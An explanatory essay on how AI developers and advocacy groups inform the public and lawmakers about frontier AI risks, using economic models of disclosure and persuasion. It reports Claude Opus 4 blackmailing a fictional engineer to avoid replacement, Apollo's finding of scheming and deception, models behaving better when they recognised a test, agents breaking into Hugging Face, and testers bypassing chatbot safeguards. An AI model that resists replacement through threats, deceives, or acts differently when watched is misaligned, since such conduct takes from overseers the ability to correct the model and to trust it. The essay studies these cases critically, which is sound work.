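# How the public learns about frontier AI capabilities and risks from developers and advocacy groups

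## Who tells the public about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called developers. Much of what citizens and lawmakers hear about the models starts with developers or with advocacy groups, which campaign to change opinion or policy on AI. The information then usually passes through an intermediary, such as a newspaper, a video channel or a legislator's staff.

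Developers and advocacy groups both have a stake in what their audience believes. They can still be honest and accurate. Developers have published unflattering results about their own products, and a campaigner can be right about a danger. But the audience has few ways to tell when a claim is accurate. Economists call this an information asymmetry, where one party knows facts that another needs and cannot readily check.

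### What a user cannot see

People who use a chatbot every day learn how well it drafts letters or fixes code. They learn little about its hazardous capabilities, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. When Anthropic ran tens of thousands of forbidden prompts through Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model in May 2025, more than 98% of the replies were harmless, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). A user who asks for a bomb recipe will almost always get a refusal, but that doesn't show whether the model is able to produce the recipe. To test what the model could do, Anthropic also used "helpful-only" versions that lacked the safeguards.

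In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT itself. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO staff got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help an attacker. The GAO acknowledged that it ran too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. It also, understandably, withheld its methods, so the public has to take the GAO's word too.

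Developers see how a model changes over months of training, but users only get the finished version. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted to. Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed this, partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Nobody could have learned this from the finished version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers across the industry keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up and their models' results in internal tests. Some of this secrecy has legitimate grounds, such as intellectual property and security.

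Other models never reach the public, or reach it late. Developers use highly capable systems for their own engineering and research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot measure the risks because they see so little of this use. The gap between internal and public models may widen. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them in-house, and a fifth expected public release. These are guesses by a small group, and interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to sell products, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting.

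### The sources and their interests

Developers want customers, investors, recruits and rules they can accept. Publishing about risk can help or hurt these aims. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told a US House committee in June 2025 that trustworthy technology "helps you grow the size of the market" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Developers also decide what to leave out. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publishing test results but allows it to redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off, because openness makes accountability possible but secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would exploit it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer withheld something to protect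 security or its own reputation. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI in September 2026 of having "redacted many important details" about a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Advocacy groups want different things. Groups that focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, want the public to treat that possibility as urgent and governments to set binding limits. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked one such group, ControlAI, for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate in January 2026 on a moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Groups that focus on immediate harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, want to draw attention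 to bias, surveillance, fraud or job loss, and some of their members regard talk of extinction as a distraction that makes developers' products sound more impressive. Industry-funded groups that oppose regulation want light rules or a single set of national rules, and they tend to talk about growth and competition with China. All of these groups need donors, who are more likely to give when they feel that a group's issue matters.

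Journalists want stories that people will read, and they work to deadlines. Academics want publications and influence, and those who study frontier models often need access, funding or a future job from the companies that make them.

Government institutes can see more than either, though their access often depends on the developers' consent and they answer to politicians. In June 2026 a UK minister told the Lords that the country's AI Security Institute had examined two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release, and offered this as evidence that the government took the subject seriously (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Governments can be opaque too. In August 2026 five US senators complained of a "black-box" process for restricting access to models, and the White House had not disclosed the contents of its new testing framework (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek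 Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

Third-party evaluators, which test a developer's models or check its claims from outside the company, need a reputation for independence but also need their next contract. Anthropic hired one of them, Apollo Research, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice, which counts in its favour. It added that it had since largely fixed a fault in the early version, and that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Readers therefore got Anthropic's own assurance about the model it released, rather than Apollo's verdict.

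### One finding, from test to hearing

Apollo's verdict appeared in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some companies say "model card", an older term that strictly covers only the model, not the product around it, though *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the two overlap in practice. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for frontier models, Google prefers model cards, Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes", and Meta has a library of 22 system cards about the AI behind Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2025) noted that some leading companies had released models without a full safety report in the months before Claude Opus 4 came out.

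The system card for Claude Opus 4 is more than 120 pages long. It covers refusals, computer hacking, biological weapons, signs of deception and the possible welfare of the model. Page 28 has a short passage about blackmail, and its later history is a good example of how a result spreads.

Anthropic's testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the replacement shared its values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. The testers designed the scenario so that the model could only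 blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly favoured milder means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (reposted by Willison, 2026). One anonymous remark doesn't establish why the team ran the test, but if it is accurate, the team was selecting for vividness before any journalist saw the result.

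Anthropic describes the conditions of the test but leaves out the number of runs and the full prompt. It also judged that extreme actions of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit" and that its concerns about the model did not amount to "a major new risk". The 84% rate applies to a scenario built to produce blackmail, while "rare" refers to the model's conduct in general.

The BBC quoted the launch announcement's sales claim that the model set "new standards for coding, advanced reasoning, and AI agents", but it took the blackmail finding from the accompanying report and put it in its headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. The headline left out the fictional company and the forced choice, which made a conditional result read like a general rule. The article included most of the conditions, but not the 84% rate. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability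 to deceive and blackmail* (2025) gave the rate only as "multiple occasions". Fortune called the test "fictional and highly contrived". On this evidence, the reporters were careful, but people who read only the headlines got a cruder story.

The BBC quoted a post on X by Aengus Lynch, who described himself as an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, saying "We see blackmail across all frontier models". This was a broader claim than the system card's blackmail passage, which compares Claude Opus 4 only with earlier Claude models. Anthropic published supporting evidence in June 2025 in *Agentic misalignment*, a study of models from several developers. It stressed that everything in the study happened in controlled simulations and that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. CivAI, a non-profit that builds demonstrations of AI risks, turned the scenario into a web page with a start button,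 *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, and told visitors that nearly all of 16 leading models were willing to blackmail when they faced replacement.

On 25 June 2025 Clark told the story to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He kept the main caveats, calling it "an extreme experimental situation" and saying Anthropic had not seen it in the real world. He left out the 84% figure and the two-option design, and changed the engineer to an executive. He then went straight to what Anthropic wanted: export controls on advanced chips, federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI across government.

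Representative Neal Dunn had read about the result in Clark's newsletter. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, he attributed it to "ChatGPT 4, Claude", products of rival companies. He also quoted a phrase about "clear instructions to the contrary", but the system card describes no such instructions. He stressed that it was an experiment, then asked whether his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry because the companies "do this safety research and publish it openly". Dunn replied that he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better". Earlier, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had asked about a related test in which a model let a fictional human die. Clark began to explain edge cases, then said "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi concluded that the answer was yes.

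Anthropic designed the test, wrote it up, publicised it and then advised Congress on how concerned to be. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Clark's reassurance misleading and accused Anthropic of knowing that matters were worse than it admitted. Members of Congress have little information with which to judge that accusation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) relied partly on Anthropic's own disclosures when it asked the company to testify about Chinese cyber-espionage. When two senators demanded information about the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, OpenAI's spokesman pointed to the report the company had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. That month ten House members wrote that they could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan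 coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

The blackmail result was still circulating in January 2026, when a peer described it in a Lords debate as "a glimpse of what losing control looks like" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Four months later, Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in its test, whereas Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. This update also came from the developer, and a clean score on such a well-known test is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the 2025 study the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test.

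### Why developers and advocates overlap

Lynch's career illustrates how loosely the labels "developer" and "advocacy group" fit. He did the work for a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), on an Anthropic fellowship but listed a different organisation, Theorem, as his affiliation. His co-authors came from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo moved the other way. He used to work at OpenAI and went on to be lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that was cited in a Lords question in January 2026, also on Parallel Parliament. At the 2025 House hearing, Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark about conflicts of interest because some of Anthropic's key staff had held roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that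 funds AI safety work.

Employees also campaign, and some sign open letters about the technology they build. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Solender (2026) covered the strong response in Washington under the headline *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. In the same week OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety rules.

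AI developers and their executives also fund political advocacy. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman has funded Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules. A speaker's employer is therefore a poor guide to the message. Hubinger's warning went against his employer's interest in keeping customers calm, but it also implied to the public that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful.

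### Four measures of understanding

Whether people end up better informed depends on how that is measured. Four measures are useful, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Factual knowledge is the holding of true beliefs on points that somebody can check. In the blackmail case, that means knowing that the company was fictional and the model was Claude.
2. Accuracy of expectations is how well a person's forecasts match what happens. Extinction can't be scored this way, so researchers have to use nearer events, or compare people's forecasts with those of skilled forecasters, which is a weaker test.
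3. Awareness of how uncertain experts are means having a picture of expert opinion that includes its spread. Someone who hears Hubinger's 10% and takes it for the agreed figure of the whole field has gained a fact and lost ground here.
4. The ability to connect a policy preference to reasons means being able to explain what a policy would do about which problem. A person might favour compulsory outside audits because developers now choose what to publish, and would care less about audits if that changed.

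The list does not include greater concern or greater support for a policy. Dunn's worry about his bank details was real, but it rested partly on a muddled account of the experiment. Two people can be equally alarmed, one because of a headline and the other after reading the system card. Support is also what the campaigns are trying to influence. A group that wants regulation succeeds when support for regulation rises, and an industry-funded opponent succeeds when it falls, so anyone who measured understanding by support would be using one side's goal as the standard.

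A fair objection is that a citizen with a job and a family may sensibly rely on someone trustworthy, worry when that person worries, and be right without being able to give a reason. That citizen would do badly on the fourth measure and possibly the first. If the trust was well placed, they should still do well on the second, because their expectations would turn out to be accurate.

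## What an interested source can make an audience believe: the economic models

Anyone who relies on an interested source trusts that it would have said something different if the facts had been different. If a developer would call its AI system safe whatever its tests had found, the audience learns nothing from the claim. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, company managers and prosecutors in mind. In their models, a sender who knows something wants to influence a receiver, who has to act on what the sender says.

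Most of the models also assume a careful receiver, who knows what the sender wants and takes it into account. Economists then look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by behaving differently given what the other does. Few citizens or members of Congress are this careful, and the results change when the receiver is less careful. The assumption is still a useful starting point, because in some of the models a source can steer even a perfectly careful audience.

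### Evidence that the audience can check

Suppose a sender can keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because somebody would catch the lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If he labels the box as holding at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If he doesn't label it, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. Buyers treat anything he withholds with "extreme skepticism", so he discloses everything.

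AI developers should end up publishing their safety test results even when the results are poor, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose the safety of a system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each developer wants the public to rate its system as highly as possible. If only developers above 0.8 publish, the silent ones average 0.4 and the public rates them accordingly, so a developer at 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once everyone above 0.4 publishes, the silent average drops to 0.2, and this continues until even the worst developer has nothing to gain from silence. Smith makes the same argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* about students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

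Grossman considered what this implied for disclosure laws. If unravelling worked for frontier AI, a law against lying would be enough to get developers to publish, without a law requiring them to.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which both economists acknowledged. Milgrom noted that the buyer in his model can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman assumed that facts are easy to communicate, and gave an example where they aren't: a doctor who couldn't explain his research on ulcers without putting the patient through medical school. A member of Congress given a 120-page system card is in a similar position to the patient.

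#### When the source may have no evidence

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold news that would move the share price when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. One answer, which Smith sets out, is that a manager may have no news and be unable to prove that. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers with no news.

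Let p be the probability that a developer has no evidence about its system's safety. Developers that have evidence publish it if it is above some threshold T and keep quiet if it is below. The silent developers are then a mixture:

- A fraction p of all developers have no evidence, and their systems average 1/2.
- A fraction (1 − p)T have evidence and hide it, and their systems average T/2.

The audience can't tell them apart, so it gives every silent developer the average rating of the mixture. A developer exactly at the threshold gets T if it publishes and this average if it doesn't, and it must be indifferent between the two:

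T = [p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0

Its positive root is (√p − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to:

T = √p / (1 + √p)

If a quarter of developers have no evidence, then p = 0.25, √p = 0.5 and T = 1/3. Developers whose tests put their systems below 1/3 say nothing. The audience rates every silent developer's system at 1/3, even one worth 0.1. A developer that really has no evidence gets this rating too, although its system is worth 1/2 on average, because others conceal low results.

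The share of developers that stay silent works out at √p, which makes it easy to see how the result changes with p.

| Developers with no evidence (p) | Results hidden below | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

A little doubt gives a lot of cover. When only one developer in a hundred lacks evidence, one in ten stays silent.

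Readers of real disclosures may be unable to tell whether a developer has no results or is withholding them. Anthropic's statement that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final Claude Opus 4 may well be true, but a reader can't check it, and a less honest developer could write the same sentence. The possibility of an inconclusive test can also hide a bad result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models sellers whose tests sometimes fail to give an answer. The seller of a bad product keeps quiet, and buyers can't distinguish this from an inconclusive result.

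Developers can also choose to have no evidence. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender who decides what to learn, at a cost, before speaking. A developer that expects to withhold a bad result can save the cost of running the test. This is an argument for compulsory testing, because if everyone knew that every developer had run a particular test, p would be zero for that test and unravelling could start again, even if publication stayed voluntary.

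Outsiders can sometimes push a developer to disclose evidence it has withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analyzed what happens when investors learn bad news on their own. Suppose a developer is withholding a result of 0.25, and independent researchers then show that its system is somewhere below 0.3. The audience now rates the silent developer at 0.15 or less, so the developer publishes its 0.25 to raise that estimate, which also reveals that it had been withholding the result.

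#### When publishing has a cost

Smith thinks a cost of disclosure is the likelier explanation for silence when a firm obviously has the information. This fits many AI cases, since developers test their systems and have trade secrets and security to protect. If publishing costs c, a developer at the threshold T gets T − c from publishing and T/2 from silence, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, developers with results below 0.2 keep quiet. Outsiders rarely know the cost, so a developer that cites security may face a large one or may have a bad result.

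Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations, and found an equilibrium where the salesman reports the k best. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent safety tests, where every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and its launch announcement has room for five. The best five will average about 86, while all 20 will average about 50. Milgrom's sceptical buyer assumes that the other 15 scores are no higher than the lowest one reported, and so estimates the average for all 20 at about 50. A reader who takes the five as typical overestimates that average by about 36 points.

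#### When the audience is too trusting

Readers who take silence at face value also change how developers behave. If they rate every silent developer at 1/2, every developer below 1/2 will keep quiet. With p = 0.25, about 63% of developers now say nothing, and their systems are worth 0.35 on average, less than the 1/2 these readers assume. A careful audience couldn't identify the bad systems either, but it would get the average right.

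Real companies, however, publish more bad news than these models predict. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers issue bad forecasts. He says this is because the managers in the models care only about today's share price, whereas real managers also worry about lawsuits and want a reputation for being forthcoming. Anthropic's decision to publish Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4 would be hard to explain with Dye's model alone.

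### Claims that nobody can check

Unlike a test result, a forecast about next year's AI systems or an estimate of the chance of extinction can't be verified before lawmakers have to act. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information, but only coarse information, if the sender and the audience want roughly similar things.

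Let θ (theta) be the amount of freedom from regulation that an AI system can safely have, again with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Only the developer knows θ. Lawmakers want to grant θ, and the developer wants θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount it wanted and the amount granted.

Exact figures can't be credible here. If b = 0.1 and lawmakers believed whatever number they heard, a developer at 0.5 would say 0.6. Lawmakers who expect this will subtract 0.1, so the developer will add more. But broad categories can survive. Suppose there are two messages, "low" for values of θ below a split x and "high" for values above it. Lawmakers respond with the average of the category they hear, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". A developer exactly at x must be indifferent, so the freedom it wants, x + b, must lie halfway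 between the two responses:

x + b = 1/4 + x/2, so x = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the split between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. Lawmakers grant 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A developer at 0.2 wants them to grant 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it voluntarily reports "low".

A third message isn't possible, because the same indifference condition makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. Three categories would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the available width is only 1. As the bias grows, the "low" category shrinks until it disappears at b = 0.25, and from that point on nothing the developer says is informative.

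The two crude messages still cut lawmakers' average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The developer would like to be believed more precisely, because its own average loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.010 if lawmakers knew θ. So even a biased developer can have a good reason to want outside auditors.

#### Admissions and reassurances

The "low" category covers less than a third of the range and "high" covers the rest. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* that firms in this model are more precise when they are doing badly. So lawmakers learn more from a developer's admission of a problem than from its reassurance. The reverse is true for an advocacy group that wants more regulation than the facts justify. With a bias of −0.1, the split moves to 0.7 and the group's alarm covers everything below that, so lawmakers should pay particular attention when such a group says a system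 is fine.

All this depends on the developer wanting only a bit more freedom than is safe. If it wants as much freedom as possible regardless of the facts, it will always send whichever message gets the most freedom. Smith shows that lawmakers then learn nothing useful and keep their prior belief. It is hard to say which description fits real developers. OpenAI lobbied for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, so developers don't simply oppose all regulation. But a rule that a company asks for may suit it for other reasons.

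Yes-or-no decisions give the developer more influence. Suppose lawmakers can only allow a system or ban it, and would allow it if they knew θ was above 0.5. The developer, whose bias is 0.1, wants it allowed whenever θ is above 0.4. If it recommends approval in exactly those cases, the average θ of the systems it recommends is 0.7, so it makes sense for lawmakers to follow the advice. They allow 60% of systems, but would allow only 50% if they knew each system's θ. They know that some of the systems they allow have a θ between 0.4 and 0.5, but not which ones.

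#### Knowing the bias

The assumption most likely to fail is that lawmakers know b, the developer's bias. Suppose they think b is 0.1 but it is really 0.25. The developer now says "high" whenever θ is above 0.15. Lawmakers respond with 0.65, although the systems described as "high" average 0.575, because they have discounted too little for bias. With frontier AI, lawmakers may not even know the direction of the bias, since a developer could exaggerate danger to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation.

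Concern for reputation doesn't guarantee honest reporting, even from experts with nothing to sell. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modelled experts who care only about seeming well informed, and whose audience later finds out what happened. These experts typically don't want to report exactly what they observed, and can credibly communicate only part of it. An AI researcher with an unusual forecast might shade it towards what the audience already expects, to avoid looking like a poor judge.

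A source can be more credible when it speaks to several audiences at once. Smith describes a model by Gigler in which a firm wants investors to believe that demand for its product is high and a competitor to believe that it is low. The firm would have no credibility if it spoke to either privately. In public, an exaggeration that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, so both can learn something from what it says. A developer that tells investors its next system will be extraordinarily powerful faces the same tradeoff if regulators are listening. The effect is weaker if the developer can speak to each privately.

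### Choosing the test

Besides deciding what to reveal, a developer can design the test that produces the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that designing the test can help a sender persuade a receiver even if the sender must publish every result truthfully and the receiver knows exactly how the test was designed. "Bayesian" means that the receiver updates beliefs correctly according to the laws of probability. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant.

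In an AI version, lawmakers initially think there is a 30% chance that a system is safe, and they will not regulate it if their estimate rises to at least 50%. The developer wants to avoid regulation whether or not the system is safe. Lawmakers always regulate if there is no test, and a perfect test would lead them not to regulate 30% of the time.

The developer can do better with a more lenient test. Suppose the test passes every safe system and also passes a fraction q of the unsafe ones. When lawmakers see a pass, their belief that the system is safe becomes

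0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

If 30% of systems are safe, and a test passes all of them along with a share q of the unsafe ones, the probability that a passing system is safe is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q). Lawmakers hold back only if this is at least 0.5, so 0.7q can be at most 0.3, and q can be at most 3/7. With q = 3/7, the test passes 30% + 30% = 60% of systems. Lawmakers then hold back twice as often as they would with a perfect test, although they know that only 30% of systems are safe.

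The audience interprets the test correctly. A fail tells them that the system is certainly unsafe, and a pass raises their belief that it is safe to exactly 0.5. Averaged over both outcomes, that belief is still 0.3, as probability theory requires. But the test doesn't make their decisions more accurate. Without it, they would regulate everything and be wrong about the 30% of systems that are safe. With it, they are wrong about the 30% that are unsafe but pass, so the developer gets all the benefit of the testing.

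Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a sender can gain when the receiver isn't already doing what the sender wants and small changes in belief wouldn't change the receiver's action. A legislature that must pass or reject a bill is like this, because its vote changes only when its belief crosses a threshold. If lawmakers instead tightened the rules in proportion to their doubts, and the developer cared equally about every step, no test would help the developer on average.

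Advocacy groups can also design tests. Someone who wants regulation could build a demonstration that every dangerous system fails, along with many harmless ones. Anthropic's blackmail scenario came close to this, since nearly every leading system failed it. When nearly every system fails a test, the results are little help in identifying the more dangerous ones, though they may still reveal something about the technology in general.

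#### What the developer can commit to

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the developer can choose any test and must report the result. A prosecutor may have a legal duty to report, but developers generally choose which of their tests to publish.

Suppose the developer in the example can quietly run the test again if the system fails. An unsafe system now passes at least one of the two attempts with probability 1 − (4/7)², or about 67%. As a result, 77% of all systems pass, and only 39% of those are safe. Lawmakers would ignore the pass and regulate if they knew about the second attempt. Otherwise, they would leave 77% of systems unregulated, most of them unsafe.

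The power to hide results hurts a developer with a careful audience and helps one with a trusting audience. A developer with a careful audience would therefore want a public register of tests. Readers of a system card are often somewhere in between, because they know roughly what a test was about but not always how many times the developer ran it, as with Anthropic's blackmail test.

### Rival sources

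Lawmakers hear from many interested sources, but competition among these sources doesn't always reveal what each one hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when it does, for evidence that the audience can check. If decision-makers are sophisticated and well informed, including about the sources' preferences, they may not need competition, because their scepticism already leads the sources to disclose everything. Otherwise, competition isn't generally enough, though it can work if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then wants to publish whatever the other wants to hide.

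Rivalry can also produce more evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) compares a single investigator with two opposing ones. Suppose investigators are rewarded only if their findings change the decision. A single investigator who has found a good argument for regulation has no reason to look for one against it, since the two would cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. With two advocates, each rewarded if their own side wins, one will look for arguments for regulation and the other for arguments against it.

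In cheap talk, whether a second expert helps depends on the direction of the experts' biases. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two fully informed experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and a debate with rebuttals can sometimes bring out the whole truth. Smith describes a related result by Battaglini, in which lawmakers punish any disagreement between the experts by doing something both dislike. This makes full honesty possible, but Battaglini also showed that the arrangement is fragile.

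In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica found that adding senders never reduces the information revealed, provided each sender can add any further information it likes to what the others reveal. The lenient safety test shows why. Out of 100 systems, it passes 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones, and lawmakers leave all 60 unregulated. Suppose an advocacy group that wants regulation then runs its own test, which proves that three of the 60 are safe. Only 27 of the remaining 57 are safe, so lawmakers' belief that any one of them is safe falls to 47%, and they regulate all 57. The developer can respond by proving that three of the systems are unsafe, which leaves 27 of each and returns the belief to 50%. The group then certifies a few more safe ones, and both sides have reason to continue until lawmakers know whether each system is safe.

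#### Why this may not work for frontier AI

An advocacy group can only take part in that contest if it can test the systems. Most groups can only use the public version of a chatbot. CivAI's web page on blackmail dramatised Anthropic's experiment, so it gave the public a second account of the same evidence. Government institutes are better placed to test the systems.

The audience also has to weigh the rivals' claims properly. People who hear one side call a system safe and the other call it dangerous may split the difference, which rewards whoever exaggerates more. Milgrom and Roberts's result for opposed interests offers some protection, but only for facts the audience can check, and much of the argument about frontier AI is about the future, which no one can check yet.

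Sources' interests may also overlap. Developers and groups that worry about existential risk disagree about what governments should do, but both can gain if people believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful. That belief brings developers customers and investors, and it makes the groups' cause seem more urgent. Krishna and Morgan's case of experts with the same bias fits that question better, so hearing both may add little. Groups that focus on immediate harms often lean towards the opposite view, so lawmakers who want to know how powerful the technology is should probably hear from them too. Rival developers have a reason to point out each other's faults, but they also share an interest in rules they find acceptable. That shared interest makes it easier for the industry to steer regulation towards its own interests, which is known as regulatory capture.

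Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing evidence is costly, each sender may disclose less because others might disclose it, and that under some conditions an extra sender leaves the audience worse off. For example, a small advocacy group might not pay for an expensive test if it expects a larger group to run it.

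### Warnings that cost something

If an audience can't check a claim or rely on the speaker's rivals, it can still look at what the speaker has to give up to make the claim. Economists call an action that requires giving something up in this way a signal. Michael Spence's 1973 example was a university degree, which employers can take as evidence of talent if talented people find it easier to get one.

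In a simple example, a developer would earn 10 by releasing a new system. It would gain 5 in reputation if people believed that it had found a serious danger and acted responsibly. If the system is dangerous, releasing it would also bring expected losses of 8 from lawsuits and lost customers, so the developer gives up only 2 by holding it back. If the system is safe, the developer gives up the full 10. Only a developer with a dangerous system would accept a delay for a reputational gain of 5, so the public can believe a warning that comes with a delay. A developer gives up nothing by issuing a warning in a press release, so it would do so whether or not its system was dangerous.

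A high cost alone doesn't make a warning credible. If holding back cost both developers 2, both would do it and the public would learn nothing. Holding back has to cost more, or bring less benefit, for the developer whose warning is false. How much real warnings have cost developers is an empirical question.

Grossman discussed warranties, which let a seller guarantee a quality that buyers can't observe. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which is more expensive for the maker of a bad car. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm that its system causes. This works for fraud or a data breach, where there is an identifiable event and somebody left to pay, but not for extinction.

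A sender can also gain credibility by visibly throwing money away. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that this "burned money" makes more kinds of communication possible, and Kartik (2005) builds on their work in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, a developer could make an exact claim of θ credible by burning 0.2θ. It would have no reason to exaggerate, because the extra freedom from a slightly higher claim would be worth exactly the extra money burned. But the developer would rather not do this, because its average loss, counting the burned money, would be 0.11, compared with 0.041 if it sends the two crude messages and 0.093 if lawmakers ignore it completely.

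Employees who resign to issue a warning are a more common case. Giving up a good salary is much easier for someone who sincerely fears what the company is building, so a resignation is decent evidence of sincerity. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because a sincere person who has misjudged the danger would resign too.

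## Agenda setting, lobbying and capture: the political theories

A source can affect policy without misleading anyone. It can get a true story onto the front page, draft a speech for a senator who already agrees with it, or send an agency so many accurate documents that the staff can't read them all. Political scientists, sociologists and legal scholars have studied this kind of influence, mostly in older industries such as trucking and banking.

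### What people think about

Agenda setting is influence over which issues people think about, rather than over what they conclude about them. The classic study is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972). It quotes the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

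During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate. They asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, then compared how much emphasis the media and the voters gave each main issue. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

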